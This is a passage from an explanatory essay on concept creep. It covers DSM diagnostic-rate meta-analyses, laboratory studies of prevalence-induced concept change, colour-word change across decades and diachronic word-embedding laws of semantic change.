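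For each disorder, Fabiano and Haslam divided the rate of diagnosis under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one. If 15% of a group had a disorder under the new rules and 10% under the old, the ratio would be 1.5, meaning the rules had loosened. A ratio below 1 meant the rules had tightened. Fabiano and Haslam collected 476 such ratios.

Across successive editions of the DSM, the average ratio of diagnosis rates under newer criteria to those under older criteria was 1.0. In a summary for The Conversation, Fabiano and Haslam report average ratios of 1.11 for the 1987 edition against the 1980 edition, 0.95 for 1994 against 1987, and 1.01 for 2013 against 1994. None differed reliably from 1. These results contradicted Haslam's earlier view in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder* (2016), which described the concept as spreading through successive editions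 in an "ever-expanding vortex".

Some disorders changed a good deal, which the average doesn't show. In *Overdiagnosis and Diagnostic Chaos*, the psychiatry blogger Awais Aftab quotes the paper's figures. In the table, an asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant, and a dash marks a figure missing from the passage he quotes.

| Disorder | 1980 to 1987 | 1987 to 1994 | 1994 to 2013 |
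|---|---|---|---|
| Attention deficit disorder, later ADHD | +18% | +33%* | +17%* |
| Autism | +50% (one study) | – | −15% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | – | +17%* | +66% |
| Binge eating disorder | – | – | +169%* |

Multiplying the three steps for ADHD gives a rise of about 84% between 1980 and 2013. This figure is rough because the steps come from different groups of people and two of them could be due to chance. By contrast, the criteria for four personality disorders tightened between 1980 and 1994.

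Eating disorders show how a diagnosis can expand without more people being diagnosed overall. Under the 1994 edition of the DSM, many people fitted only a leftover category, "eating disorder not otherwise specified". The 2013 edition relaxed the rules for anorexia and bulimia to shrink this category. For example, a woman no longer had to have stopped menstruating to be diagnosed with anorexia. A woman who was starving herself but still had periods had an eating disorder under both editions, and only its name changed. Fabiano and Haslam found that anorexia and bulimia had inflated and the leftover category had deflated.

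Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that the 2020 result contrasts with earlier analyses of the wording of the criteria. *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness* does this kind of analysis, classing each change to the criteria for 81 disorders by whether it could in theory let in more people or fewer. Counting changes this way can make a revision look looser than it is in practice. A new clause may admit only a handful of people whom the old criteria would have excluded, and counting patients shows this.

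Counting patients also has a weakness, which Fabiano and Haslam illustrate with a hypothetical study that diagnoses schizophrenia in hospital inpatients. Most people ill enough to be in hospital would probably meet both the strict and the loose criteria, so the study could miss a lower threshold that made a large difference among people with mild symptoms. The effect on the average depends on how many of the 123 studies drew on severely ill patients.

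Clinicians can also apply an unchanged rule more loosely. According to *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders*, patients' greater willingness to report distress and doctors' readiness to treat it as illness have probably inflated rates of these disorders in general medical settings, but such drift is less likely in population surveys in which trained interviewers ask standard questions. The studies that Fabiano and Haslam pooled compared the written rules, so their average of 1.0 does not show that family doctors diagnose depression as strictly as they did in 1980.

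The meta-analysis also leaves out horizontal creep, because a new disorder has no earlier rate to compare with. The manual listed 265 disorders in 1980 and 297 in 1994, according to *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. According to *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, Mark Zimmerman and Robert Spitzer thought that almost all of the growth in labels came from describing known problems more precisely. For example, splitting one disorder into three adds two labels without adding any patients. Fabiano and Haslam nevertheless think that horizontal creep "has surely occurred", and the 2013 edition did add diagnoses for relatively mild cognitive decline and for frequent temper outbursts in children.

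### Which claims of creep survive

There is good evidence that psychiatrists loosened their diagnostic rules for ADHD between 1980 and 1987 and for generalised anxiety disorder between 1994 and 2013. The evidence does not support the broader claim that they steadily loosened their rules across disorders from 1980 to 2013. Anyone who cites concept creep to explain a rise in diagnoses therefore needs to specify the disorder and the edition of the DSM.

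Contrary to prediction, "anxiety" and "depression" did not shift to milder contexts in print. People may still use both words for milder troubles than they once did, but the severity index cannot show whether they do. In psychology, "trauma" did shift to milder contexts, but the effect is small. It gets some added support from "perception", which moved in the opposite direction.

Claims of horizontal creep are stronger when based on identifiable new cases than when based on a rising breadth score. "Mental health" broadened no faster than "perception" in psychology abstracts, so its broadening is weak evidence of creep. The earlier studies of harm words did not rely on breadth alone. "Addiction" broadened while "prejudice" narrowed slightly in the same collection of abstracts, so a general change in the texts cannot explain both. "Addiction" also gained new neighbours, such as "gaming", which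 are easier to explain by a wider concept than by noise in the measure.

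## Laboratory experiments with blue dots, threatening faces and research proposals

Texts and diagnostic manuals can show that a concept widened, but they rarely show why, because the cases people met were changing over the same years. Haslam and Sunstein both raise the possibility that people stretch a concept when clear cases of it become rare. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, where they control which cases people see. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reported seven such studies, using colours, faces and research ethics, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They called this stretching prevalence-induced concept change.

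Adjusting a concept in this way can be sensible, as when a shopper counts a speckled banana as ripe because yellow ones have run short. But a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault just because assaults have become rare. The researchers wanted to know whether people can keep a concept fixed when they should.

### Seven studies with one design

In Study 1, Harvard students (21 in total) each judged 1,000 dots, one at a time. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue", without feedback. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and for the first 200 trials a computer drew dots equally often from the purple half and the blue half. Some students saw the same mix until the end. For the others, the share from the blue half fell to 40%, then 28%, then 16%, and finally 6%, where it stayed from trial 351 onwards.

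Students who saw a steady mix of dots judged them much the same way at the end as at the start, but students who saw blue dots become less common began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

Studies 2 to 5 tested whether the effect would persist after changes to this procedure. Levari and his co-authors told some students beforehand that blue dots would become less common. They asked others to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and offered some of these a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent participants. They made the blue dots rare either gradually or all at once. They also reversed the procedure by increasing the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and students became less willing to call a dot blue.

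Study 6 replaced the dots with computer-generated faces. On each of 800 trials, students saw one face from a series of 60 that ranged from not very threatening to very threatening, and decided whether the person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, students counted more of the faces in between as threats.

In Study 7, students acted as members of a board deciding whether to approve research on human participants, and read 240 short proposals. In one harmless proposal, participants would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would be given a plant described as a remedy for itching that would in fact cause it. In a clearly unethical one, they would lick frozen human faeces. Unethical proposals made up a third of the first 96 and about 4% of the last 72. Students who saw unethical proposals become rarer rejected more of the ambiguous ones at the end than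 at the start.

| Study | Participants analysed | Condition compared with a steady mix | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | fewer blue dots | 12.50 (8.85 to 16.09) |
| 2 | 39 | fewer blue dots, with a warning | 21.74 (17.83 to 25.77) |
| 3 | 91 | fewer blue dots | 21.98 (18.44 to 25.49) |
| 3 | | with an instruction to be consistent | 27.84 (23.72 to 31.88) |
| 3 | | with the instruction and the bonus | 15.34 (12.13 to 18.38) |
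| 4 | 37 | gradual fall in blue dots | 15.92 (11.63 to 20.36) |
| 4 | | sudden fall in blue dots | 15.26 (11.04 to 19.45) |
| 5 | 22 | more blue dots | −8.13 (−12.31 to −4.05) |
| 6 | 48 | fewer threatening faces | 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53) |
| 7 | 84 | fewer unethical proposals | 5.10 (3.09 to 7.10) |

The coefficients come from a statistical model that predicted each answer from the student's group, the trial number and the item's place on its scale. Each coefficient measures how much the change over time differed between the groups, depending on where the item lay, with zero meaning no difference. The researchers did not convert the coefficients into percentage points or distance along the scale, so they are better evidence that a shift occurred than of how large it was. They also depend on how each scale was numbered, so the higher figures for dots do not mean that colour judgments are less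 stable than ethical ones.

Study 3 is the best test of whether people can resist the effect. The students who could earn a bonus shifted less than those without instruction, which suggests that effort helps somewhat. But the students who received only the instruction shifted more, which is hard to explain. With 91 people in four groups, these differences may not appear again in a larger sample.

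### Judging a case by its place among recent cases

According to range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, people judge an item partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest items they have met (its range value, *R*) and partly by how many of those items it exceeds (its frequency value, *F*). The judgment *J* is a weighted average of the two:

*J* = *w* × *R* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

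Suppose that *w* is one half and that a person calls a dot blue when *J* is above 0.5. Six dots have blueness scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The dot scoring 4 lies 40% of the way from the lowest score to the highest, so *R* is 0.4. It scores higher than two of the other five dots, so *F* is also 0.4. *J* is therefore 0.4, and the person says the dot is not blue.

If blue dots become rare, the scores might be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The dot scoring 4 has the same *R* as before, but it exceeds four of the other five dots, so *F* is 0.8 and *J* is 0.6. The person now calls the same dot blue.

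The theory also predicts how to remove the effect. If a much bluer dot scoring 25 replaces the one scoring 10, *R* falls to 0.16 and *J* to 0.48, and the dot scoring 4 no longer counts as blue. Levari (2022) tested this by extending the range of the rarer category as its members became less common. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that the effect shrank or disappeared. If harm concepts work the same way, a shove would come to look more serious as assaults became rarer, unless the few remaining assaults were worse than any that people had encountered before.

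Parducci's theory could describe a change in how people see the dots or only in how they use the word "blue". *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that replicated the shift for blue, with a size and timing that the theory could predict. In a separate task, participants rated how similar colours were without naming them. Their ratings also depended on whether the two categories were equally common or one made up 90% of the items, so the change probably involves more than word choice.

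Robert Wilson offered another model in 2018, which Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, describe. It gives the probability *p* that a person calls the current dot blue:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*f* + *b*₂*F* + *b*₃*C*)))

Here *f* is the current dot, *F* (not Parducci's *F*) is a running total of earlier dots, and *C* is a running total of the person's earlier answers, with recent ones counting most in both totals. The *b* terms are weights fitted to each person's answers. People judge each dot in contrast to earlier ones, so a dot looks bluer after a run of purple ones. They also tend to repeat their earlier answers. The shift is larger when the contrast effect is stronger and smaller when the tendency to repeat is stronger.

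Devine and his co-authors used this model to compare 60 adults averaging 22 years old with 60 averaging 70. Both groups did the dot task and the ethics task. The older adults shifted less in both, and the model suggests this was partly because they repeated their earlier answers more. The result is relevant to Hansen and Liao's comparison of age groups, which would be more reliable if older people adjusted their concepts less, but repeating a key press for an hour is very different from keeping the concept of racism one learned at twenty.

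### Feedback can reverse the effect

Research on visual search had long found the opposite. In one experiment, people looking for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of luggage missed many more of them when the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. They became less willing to report a weapon as weapons became rare, whereas Levari's students became more willing to call a dot blue as blue dots became rare.

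Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference largely to feedback. They analysed the answers of 51 people who each judged two series of 600 dots, in which the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after trial 200. In one series only, a message after each answer told participants whether it was correct. Without feedback, participants called more dots blue as blue dots became rare, as in Levari's studies, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue. In a pilot study, the shift without feedback was about 0.6 standard deviations, and the opposite shift with feedback was about 1.2.

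The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they press each key. If they press "not blue" more and more often, they may suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback notice their mistakes instead. Once most dots are purple, most mistakes are purple dots called blue, so these people become stricter.

For "blue", the feedback could only enforce a convention, because the researchers had chosen the midpoint of the range as the point where blue began. People who received feedback learned to apply that boundary. A school could likewise train teachers on incidents with official answers, but those answers would depend on someone's definition of bullying. The effect of such training may last after the feedback stops. In a second experiment, on whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, people who had first done a series with feedback did not widen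 their category in a later series without it.

Shifts without feedback are also less reliable when the right answer is clearer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience of blood samples to look for abnormal white cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter about what they called abnormal if they received feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. The researchers note that the widening effect has been robust for judgments without a clear standard, such as whether a colour is blue, and inconsistent for others, such as whether two photographs show the same face. The lack of a shift without feedback may also be partly because the fall to 20% was milder than Levari's fall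 to 6%. Harm concepts lack an agreed standard, so on this evidence judgments of harm are more likely to shift than judgments of medical images.

### Mental illness and body size

One experiment used a concept that Haslam had discussed, mental illness. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, adapted Study 7 by replacing the research proposals with descriptions of people's behaviour. Some behaviours were clear symptoms, such as being unable to tell what is real; some were ambiguous, such as having few social contacts and tending to withdraw; and some were healthy, such as smacking one's lips while eating. The participants were 138 students, none of them studying medicine or psychology.

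As clear symptoms became rare, students became more likely to count a description as mental illness. The effect was small, with an odds ratio of 1.66 (p = 0.02) for the interaction between group and trial number. Simulations suggested that a study of this size would detect such an effect only about 65% of the time, so the result needs replicating. If it holds, better treatment of severe illness could make milder distress look more like illness, which the researchers suggest is one possible reason depression has not become rarer as treatment has spread.

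Sean Devine and other colleagues tested judgments of bodies, and Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports that showing women many thin bodies changed what they considered a normal weight. If the dot studies apply here, women should more readily call a middling body overweight when heavier ones become rare. Albrecht and Spektor write that the effect does not occur in judgments of male body size, and argue that learned stereotypes may decide where it appears. Their first claim overstates the later study they cite. According to its title, a change in the prevalence of muscular bodies, but not of thin ones, biased young men's judgments. The effect may therefore depend on which differences between bodies people have learned to care about.

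### A small network that shifted the other way

Albrecht and Spektor also tested whether a machine-learning model would show the effect. They trained a small recurrent network, which processes items in order and keeps a short memory of earlier ones, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories divided at 0.5. The first 500 training items were evenly spread, but 90% of the last 500 came from the lower half. The labelling rule stayed the same throughout.

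They then tested the network on 999 items, of which 838 belonged to the common category and 161 to the rare one. It recognised virtually all of the common items (a recall of 1.00) but only 61% of the rare ones, so it put about 63 rare items in the common category. Levari's students had moved the boundary in the opposite direction, putting more items in the rare category.

A model behaves in this way because training adjusts it to make as few errors as possible, and errors about common items add up faster. Suppose a network cannot tell apart 100 dots of intermediate colour, 90 labelled "purple" and 10 labelled "blue". Calling them all purple produces 10 errors and calling them all blue produces 90, so training pushes the network towards purple. A network that had learned Albrecht and Spektor's labelling rule exactly would not have shifted, since the rule never changed, so the result reflects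 imperfect learning. Developers can counteract the shift by giving more weight to errors about the rare category.

Albrecht and Spektor conclude that simple learning from a sequence does not produce the human effect. But their comparison is uneven because the network received the correct label for every training item. This is closer to Lyu's condition with feedback, in which people also favoured the common category, than to Levari's studies. Albrecht and Spektor tested the network without feedback, as Levari had tested his students, but it had already learned its boundary from labelled items.

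The two effects could work against each other in a value model. People labelling online comments usually receive no immediate feedback, so they might count milder remarks as abusive on days when clear abuse is rare. A model trained on their labels might miss some of the rare abusive comments because most comments are acceptable. Predicting the net result would require knowing the mix of comments the labellers saw and how heavily training weighted each kind of error.

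Albrecht and Spektor's network is tiny, and they acknowledge that more complex systems might behave differently. There seem to be no published tests of the effect on large language models. A language model that judges each comment in a separate conversation has no recent comments to compare it with, so the human mechanism could affect its judgments only through the labels it learned from. If it judges 200 comments in one conversation, the earlier ones could influence its later answers, and researchers could test this with Levari's design almost unchanged.

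### Colours on a measured scale, ethics on a rated one

Students' judgments of colour shifted in the same direction as their judgments of ethics. So the way people apply a concept can shift even when the concept involves no values, and a widening concept of harm need not reflect politics or moral confusion. But these experiments moved one boundary in each domain by changing what people saw, and they do not show that such changes are equally likely for colour and harm concepts outside the laboratory. Historical records would be needed to tell whether colour words have shifted over decades.

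The two kinds of judgment differ in how researchers can measure a shift. Levari placed each dot on his scale by its screen settings, which ranged from 100 units of red and 155 of blue for the most purple dot to 1 unit of red and 254 of blue for the most blue. Lyu and her co-authors also gave the colours as coordinates in a standard system for describing light, but warned that these were approximate because participants used their own screens. Someone with a light meter could check in fifty years that a dot was the same colour, even if people had started calling it something else.

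The scale for research proposals, like the one for faces, was based on ratings. Levari and his co-authors wrote 381 proposals and recruited 361 Americans online to rate whether each experiment should be allowed, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). They excluded five raters and called a proposal's average rating its "objective ethicality", while acknowledging that such ratings are subjective. Proposals averaging above 6 counted as ethical, those above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and the rest as unethical.

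A rated scale works well enough for an experiment lasting an hour. The wording of the itching proposal stays the same from the first trial to the last, so if students are more willing to reject it at the end, their judgments have shifted. The ratings help researchers choose comparable proposals, and the raters agreed closely with one another (a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is the maximum).

A rated scale is less useful for comparisons over decades because the raters' standards may also drift. Suppose, using invented figures, that raters gave the itching proposal an average of 6.5 in 1970 and 5 in 2018. Researchers could not tell from these ratings whether people in 1970 were too lenient or people in 2018 too strict. Ratings can also depend on the other items in a batch. Each of Levari's raters judged 76 proposals of mixed quality, and range-frequency theory implies that they would have rated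 the itching proposal higher after a long run of worse ones. The ratings are therefore open to the same effect that the experiment was designed to detect.

A light meter can record that a person's boundary for blue has moved, and how far, but it can't settle where blue ought to begin. Levari and his co-authors say that there is no objectively correct answer to whether one of their dots is blue.

### From an hour to half a century

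Based on their results, Levari and his co-authors suggest that people who work to reduce a social problem may fail to notice their success, because they judge each new case against conditions that their work has already improved. This might help explain why most people think the world is getting worse despite falling poverty and violence.

The shift in the laboratory may be temporary. Albrecht and Spektor point out that range-frequency theory leaves open whether people's categories change permanently or only while they are seeing a particular mix of items. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common, which suggests that the boundary follows recent experience. The boundary could still move a long way over decades if experience changed permanently, as it might if serious violence kept falling. Children might then learn the word "violence" from milder examples than their parents did,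 and so start with a wider concept even if no adult had permanently changed theirs.

The experiments fit vertical creep better than other kinds of concept creep, because each one arranged items along a single scale and let the boundary move. None of them introduced a new kind of case, so they cannot explain how the concept of bullying spread from schools to offices. They also do not explain why Volk and his co-authors dropped the criterion of repetition, which is not a point on a scale.

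The laboratory effect is also a poor explanation for the 1994 widening of psychiatrists' rule on which events count as traumatic for a PTSD diagnosis. The effect depends on rarity, but the rule was widened after evidence that such events were common. A committee can also debate a written rule for months, while Levari's students judged each dot in a moment. The effect is more likely in everyday speech, where people apply words quickly and without consulting a rule.

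Researchers could test whether the effect lasts outside the laboratory by asking teachers from violent and peaceful schools to judge the same descriptions of incidents. If it does, teachers in peaceful schools should call more of the mild incidents bullying. They might do so for other reasons, such as stricter school policies, so it would help to follow teachers who moved from one kind of school to the other. Speerforck and colleagues note that their study leaves the influence of longer exposure unknown. The other experiments do too, because they took place in single sessions or over a few hundred trials.

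## Colour names and other perceptual words over decades

In 1978, speakers of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, had one word that covered green, blue and dark colours. They now have separate words for green and blue, according to *Sunlight exposure cannot explain “grue” languages*. If colour words can change this much in about forty years, perceptual concepts may be less stable than people assume when they contrast them with harm concepts. The blue-dot experiments do not settle this, because they followed people's judgments over a series of trials, not decades. To measure change over decades, researchers have to return to the same language and ask its speakers to name colours again.

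### Colour words measured twice

Most evidence on colour naming compares many languages instead of following one over time. The World Color Survey records how speakers of 110 languages named 320 colour samples. Regularities in the data supported Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 theory that languages gain basic colour words in a more or less fixed order. A language with very few basic colour words might have only black, white and red, while English has at least eleven. *Communication efficiency of color naming across languages provides a new framework* (2020) criticises the survey because its instructions were complex and its samples mixed up differences in hue with differences in saturation, which probably affected the colours people chose as the best examples of each word.

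Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, found that languages with very different colour vocabularies are all nearly as efficient as possible. A vocabulary is efficient in this sense if no equally simple one would let a listener work out more accurately which colour the speaker has in mind. One word for neighbouring greens and blues can be efficient, because a listener who guesses a shade in the middle will not be far wrong. A word that covered yellow and blue but not the greens between them would be about as simple but much less useful.

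Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether a language stays efficient as it changes, in *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (2021). They compared recent Nafaanra colour words with those used four decades earlier. The naming had changed but remained close to the theoretical best efficiency. They also found that random drift would be unlikely to produce this result, even if the colour categories kept a sensible structure. The words and their boundaries changed within limits set by how colours resemble one another.

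The best-documented change comes from the Himba, a people in north-west Namibia. When researchers tested them in 2004, they had five basic colour words, including *burou*, which covered both green and blue. In *Augmenting a colour lexicon*, Mylonas, Caparos and Davidoff (2022) showed 55 speakers 600 colours on a calibrated screen and counted seven basic words. The new ones were *grine* for green and *vinde* for brown. Both probably came from Herero, a closely related language that had borrowed them from a European one. Grandison, Davies and Sowden had already reported a new Himba colour word in *The evolution of GRUE*.

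Some of this growth may come from a change of method. The 2004 study used only strongly saturated colours, whereas the later one included dull ones. Mylonas and colleagues also counted basic words with a new statistical model, which gave sixteen for English instead of the usual eleven. The change of method can hardly explain *grine*, however, since 51 of the 55 speakers used it, for 12.4% of all the colours they named.

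| Language | Earlier measurement | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Nafaanra | one word for green, blue and dark colours (1978) | separate words for green and blue |
| Himba | five basic words (2004) | seven, adding green and brown (2022) |
| Japanese | a study published in 1987 | a new basic word for light blue (2017) |
| English | eleven basic words (studies from 1987 and 1995) | thirteen, adding lilac and turquoise (2016) |

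Mylonas and colleagues cite the Japanese and English studies in their review of earlier work. The English result is less secure than the Himba result because it rests partly on comparing an online experiment open to anyone with older studies. If it is right, English speakers have begun to treat turquoise as a separate colour between blue and green, and "blue" now covers fewer shades.

In all four languages the vocabulary grew, and a new word often took shades away from an old one, as when *burou* lost its greens. That is the opposite of concept creep, in which an existing word comes to cover more cases. Part of the reason may be that nearly every colour already has some name. The Himba speakers gave no name in only 665 of 33,000 responses, or about 2%, so a colour word can usually expand only by taking shades from its neighbours. A rude remark need not fall under any harm concept, so "bullying"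 can expand to include it without any other word shrinking. Some linguists, however, think that new colour words arise in regions that speakers had named inconsistently or not at all, so the contrast may not be absolute.

People probably gain colour words because they need them. *Sunlight exposure cannot explain "grue" languages* rejects the idea that strong sun discolours the lens of the eye and so leads people to merge green with blue. Japanese once had one word, *ao*, for both colours, and gained *midori*, its word for green, some time after 750. There is no sign that sunlight weakened much in Japan or Ghana while their languages changed. Dyes and manufacturing are a likelier cause of the new words, since they produce objects that differ only in colour.

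Mylonas and colleagues also compared two kinds of algorithm for learning the Himba categories, one that grouped colours only by how alike they look and one that learned from the names speakers gave. They concluded that perception explains the categories only to some extent and that language and culture matter more. The date of the labels can therefore matter even for a concept as perceptual as green. A model trained on Himba answers from 2004 would learn to call a leaf *burou*, while one trained on the later answers would mostly learn to call it *grine*.

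### Boundaries and the ability to tell colours apart

A Himba speaker in 2004 used the same colour name for a leaf and the sky but could presumably see that they differed. A word's boundary may change without a change in people's ability to tell cases apart, and vice versa. The two are still partly linked, because colours with the same name can look more alike than the measured distance between them would suggest, an effect psychologists call categorical perception.

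Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, tested 43 Himba speakers on their new boundary between green and blue. Each trial showed twelve coloured squares arranged like a clock face, eleven of them identical. Participants pressed a key to show whether the odd one was on the left or the right. The odd square sometimes had the same colour name as the others and sometimes a different one, but the measured colour difference was about the same either way.

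Himba participants gave the correct answer on 96% of trials whether or not the odd square had a different name, but the name affected speed. Himba and British participants together took an average of 0.90 seconds to respond across the green–blue boundary and 1.01 seconds within one category. In 2005, researchers had found no such effect at this boundary among the Himba, who then had one word for both colours. The new word may have caused the effect, but the earlier study used a memory task, so the results are not strictly comparable.

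The study also tested a second boundary, to separate the effect of language from that of the colours themselves. Himba has a boundary between *serandu*, a large reddish category, and *burou*, in a region where English speakers use "purple", "lilac" and "pink". Himba participants were 47 milliseconds faster across that boundary than within either category. British participants, who had different names for the two colours in every pair, were only 16 milliseconds faster on the same comparison.

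These results suggest that a colour boundary mainly affects how quickly people notice a difference. They do not rule out an effect on finer discrimination, because the squares on the green–blue test differed by about six times the smallest difference the researchers assumed people can see. Wakui and colleagues also note that the effect is weak or absent in many tasks that only require people to tell colours apart. They describe an earlier study in which Himba and Western participants sorting a range of colours ignored the boundaries of their own words and split the range into two equal halves.

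### Whether people still agree on which act is worse

The equivalent for harm would be people who disagree about what counts as abuse but agree on which of two acts is worse. Suppose people of all periods would rank acts in the same order of severity *s*, and an act falls under the concept when *s* is greater than a threshold *t*. If only *t* changes, every case covered by the narrower concept also falls under the wider one. So if some cases left the concept while others entered it, more than the threshold must have changed.

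Vertical creep in "bullying" could pass this test, because the word came to include the one-off joke at the meeting and seems to have kept the months of intimidation it already covered. The American Psychiatric Association's rule on traumatic events fails it. The 2013 revision excluded the natural death of a relative but admitted people who had felt no fear, and moving a single threshold on a shared scale could not have done both.

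Even a concept that widens steadily may not widen in order of severity. Olweus's definition of bullying required repetition, so it included weekly taunts but excluded a single savage beating. Dropping that requirement made the beating count as bullying without anyone having to change their mind about how bad it was. A researcher who looked only at the labels might conclude that people had come to take beatings more seriously.

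Some evidence suggests that people at the same date share a ranking. The Americans who rated research proposals for Levari and his co-authors agreed closely about which were more acceptable, but they all rated them in the same period. Political groups agree less. In the surveys by Harper and his co-authors, conservatives and liberals each rated some acts higher as terrorism than the other side did. These ratings measure how well an act fits the word "terrorism", not how bad it is, but it is hard to explain them by saying that one group has a lower threshold.

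Rankings of deviance can also change over decades. American psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, but many people who now accept it would not place it on a scale of deviance at all. The order of colours in the spectrum does not change in this way. The Himba renamed the greens, but an instrument can confirm that green still lies between yellow and blue.

Researchers could use the ratings that McGrath and Haslam collected for the Harm Concept Breadth Scale to test whether people with broad and narrow concepts differ mainly in their thresholds. That would be the case if both groups put the scale's forty situations in nearly the same order. A stricter test would present pairs of acts and ask which is worse, then ask separately which of them counts as abuse, and repeat both questions with new participants after twenty or thirty years. If judgments of which act is worse stayed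 stable while judgments of what counts as abuse changed, comparisons would be a more durable record of people's values than labels are.

### Which words change fastest

How common a word is may affect how fast its meaning changes, so "blue", a very common word, may drift at a different rate from "bullying", which was once rare. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, looked for such effects in six collections of English, French, German and Chinese text, the longest covering two centuries. They gave each word an embedding for each decade, rotated the embeddings to align the decades, and measured how far the word moved from one decade to the next.

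They summarised the results in one formula, where Δ is a word's rate of change, *f* its frequency and *d* a score for its number of senses:

Δ ∝ *f*^*a* × *d*^*b*

The exponent *a* ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 across the collections, so common words changed more slowly. The exponent *b* ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, so words with more senses changed faster once frequency was held constant. Hamilton and his co-authors suggest that people may be more likely to use rare words in mistaken new ways, or less willing to accept a new use of a common word. Either explanation would predict that "blue" changes more slowly than "bullying", even if it made no difference that one word names a colour and the other a harm.

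Hamilton and colleagues checked whether the words that appear near a given word also tend to appear near each other, rather than counting dictionary senses. "Mail" and "letter" appear near "postage" and near each other, so "postage" scores low. The highest scorers included "yet", "always" and "even", which have few senses but appear in all kinds of contexts. The score is therefore closer to a measure of semantic breadth than a count of senses, and the second law may mean only that words already used in varied contexts later change more.

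The first law does not necessarily contradict the finding that rising use of "trauma" preceded its drift into milder contexts. The law concerns how common a word is, whereas the trauma study concerned how the word's use varied from year to year. A rare word that is becoming popular could change quickly and then settle once it is common.

Both laws are in dispute. A rare word appears in few sentences each decade, so its estimated position will vary even if its meaning does not, and this noise looks like rapid change. Hamilton and his co-authors knew this and chose a type of embedding that they thought avoided the problem, but Dubossarsky and his co-authors still found the same pattern for frequency in their shuffled texts. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, calls the question open. It reports that the objection from Dubossarsky and his co-authors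 also covered the law on number of senses and a third law, on how typical a word is of its group.

Many concrete words have changed meaning. Baes and colleagues take several examples from the linguist Leonard Bloomfield's *Language* (1933). "Meat" comes from an Old English word for all food and narrowed to flesh. "Cheek" used to mean the jaw. "Dog" once named a particular breed and widened to all dogs, much as a harm concept widens, though no one would attribute that change to moral sensitivity. Concrete words might still change more slowly than abstract ones, because each generation can learn "dog" from the same animals but learns "abuse" partly from what other people say about abuse. Hamilton and colleagues did not include concreteness in their model, so their results cannot confirm this.

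Those shifts date back to Old and Middle English, but concrete words can also change within a generation. Hamilton and his co-authors date the shift in "broadcast", which had meant scattering seed, to about 1920, when radio arrived. They also warn against mistaking new contexts for a new meaning. In their texts, the contexts in which "male" appeared changed a lot in the twentieth century because writers began to use it in discussions of gender equality, but it still applied to the same people.

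Names for everyday objects have been fairly stable. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* compares how people named common objects with results from 45 years earlier. It measures disagreement with a statistic, *H*, which is 0 if everyone gives the same name and rises as answers vary more. The average *H* was 0.56 in the original study and 0.55 in the new one, and everyone said "dog" both times. But the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.64, so agreement on individual objects had changed. Everyone in the original study said "ashtray" for one object, but its *H* rose from 0 to 2.61, as much disagreement as if six names had been equally popular.

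The ashtray result probably reflects a change in smoking more than a change in the word's meaning. People who have never used an ashtray may not recognise one, but they might still apply the word correctly if told what the object was for. *H* can also miss a real change. If everyone had used one name in the first study and a different one in the second, *H* would have been 0 in both.

### A fair comparison between harm words and perceptual words

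The study of "mental health", "mental illness" and "perception" by Baes and her co-authors comes close to comparing harm words with perceptual words in one collection of texts. But "perception" is an abstract word for a process, so it is not a perceptual concept in the way that "blue" or "loud" is. A direct test would track harm words and words for colours, sounds, tastes and textures through the same texts over the same decades.

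The lists would need to match in frequency, since "blue" is so much more common than "bullying", and in how fast that frequency grew. They would also need to match in number of senses, which researchers should take from a dictionary published at the start of the period. A score based on contexts would build part of the outcome into the matching. Neutral comparison words and a shuffled copy of the texts would help to identify change that comes from the texts or the method. Researchers could then extend Hamilton's model:

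log Δ = *a* log *f* + *b* log *d* + *c h* + decade + word

Here *h* is 1 for a harm word and 0 for a perceptual one, and the last two terms allow for differences between decades and between individual words. A value of *c* clearly above zero would mean that harm words change faster than perceptual words of similar frequency and variety. Controlling for concreteness could remove this difference, because colour words are concrete and that may be why they are stable. The researchers should report the result with and without this control.

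Such a study would still miss much of the change in colour words. The phrase "a blue coat" does not specify the shade, so people could stop calling turquoise blue without leaving any trace in the text. The measure would also detect any shift in a word's meaning, including narrowing, whereas concept creep is a claim about widening. Researchers would therefore need to supplement the texts with judgments of fixed cases, using measured samples for colour and written descriptions for harm.

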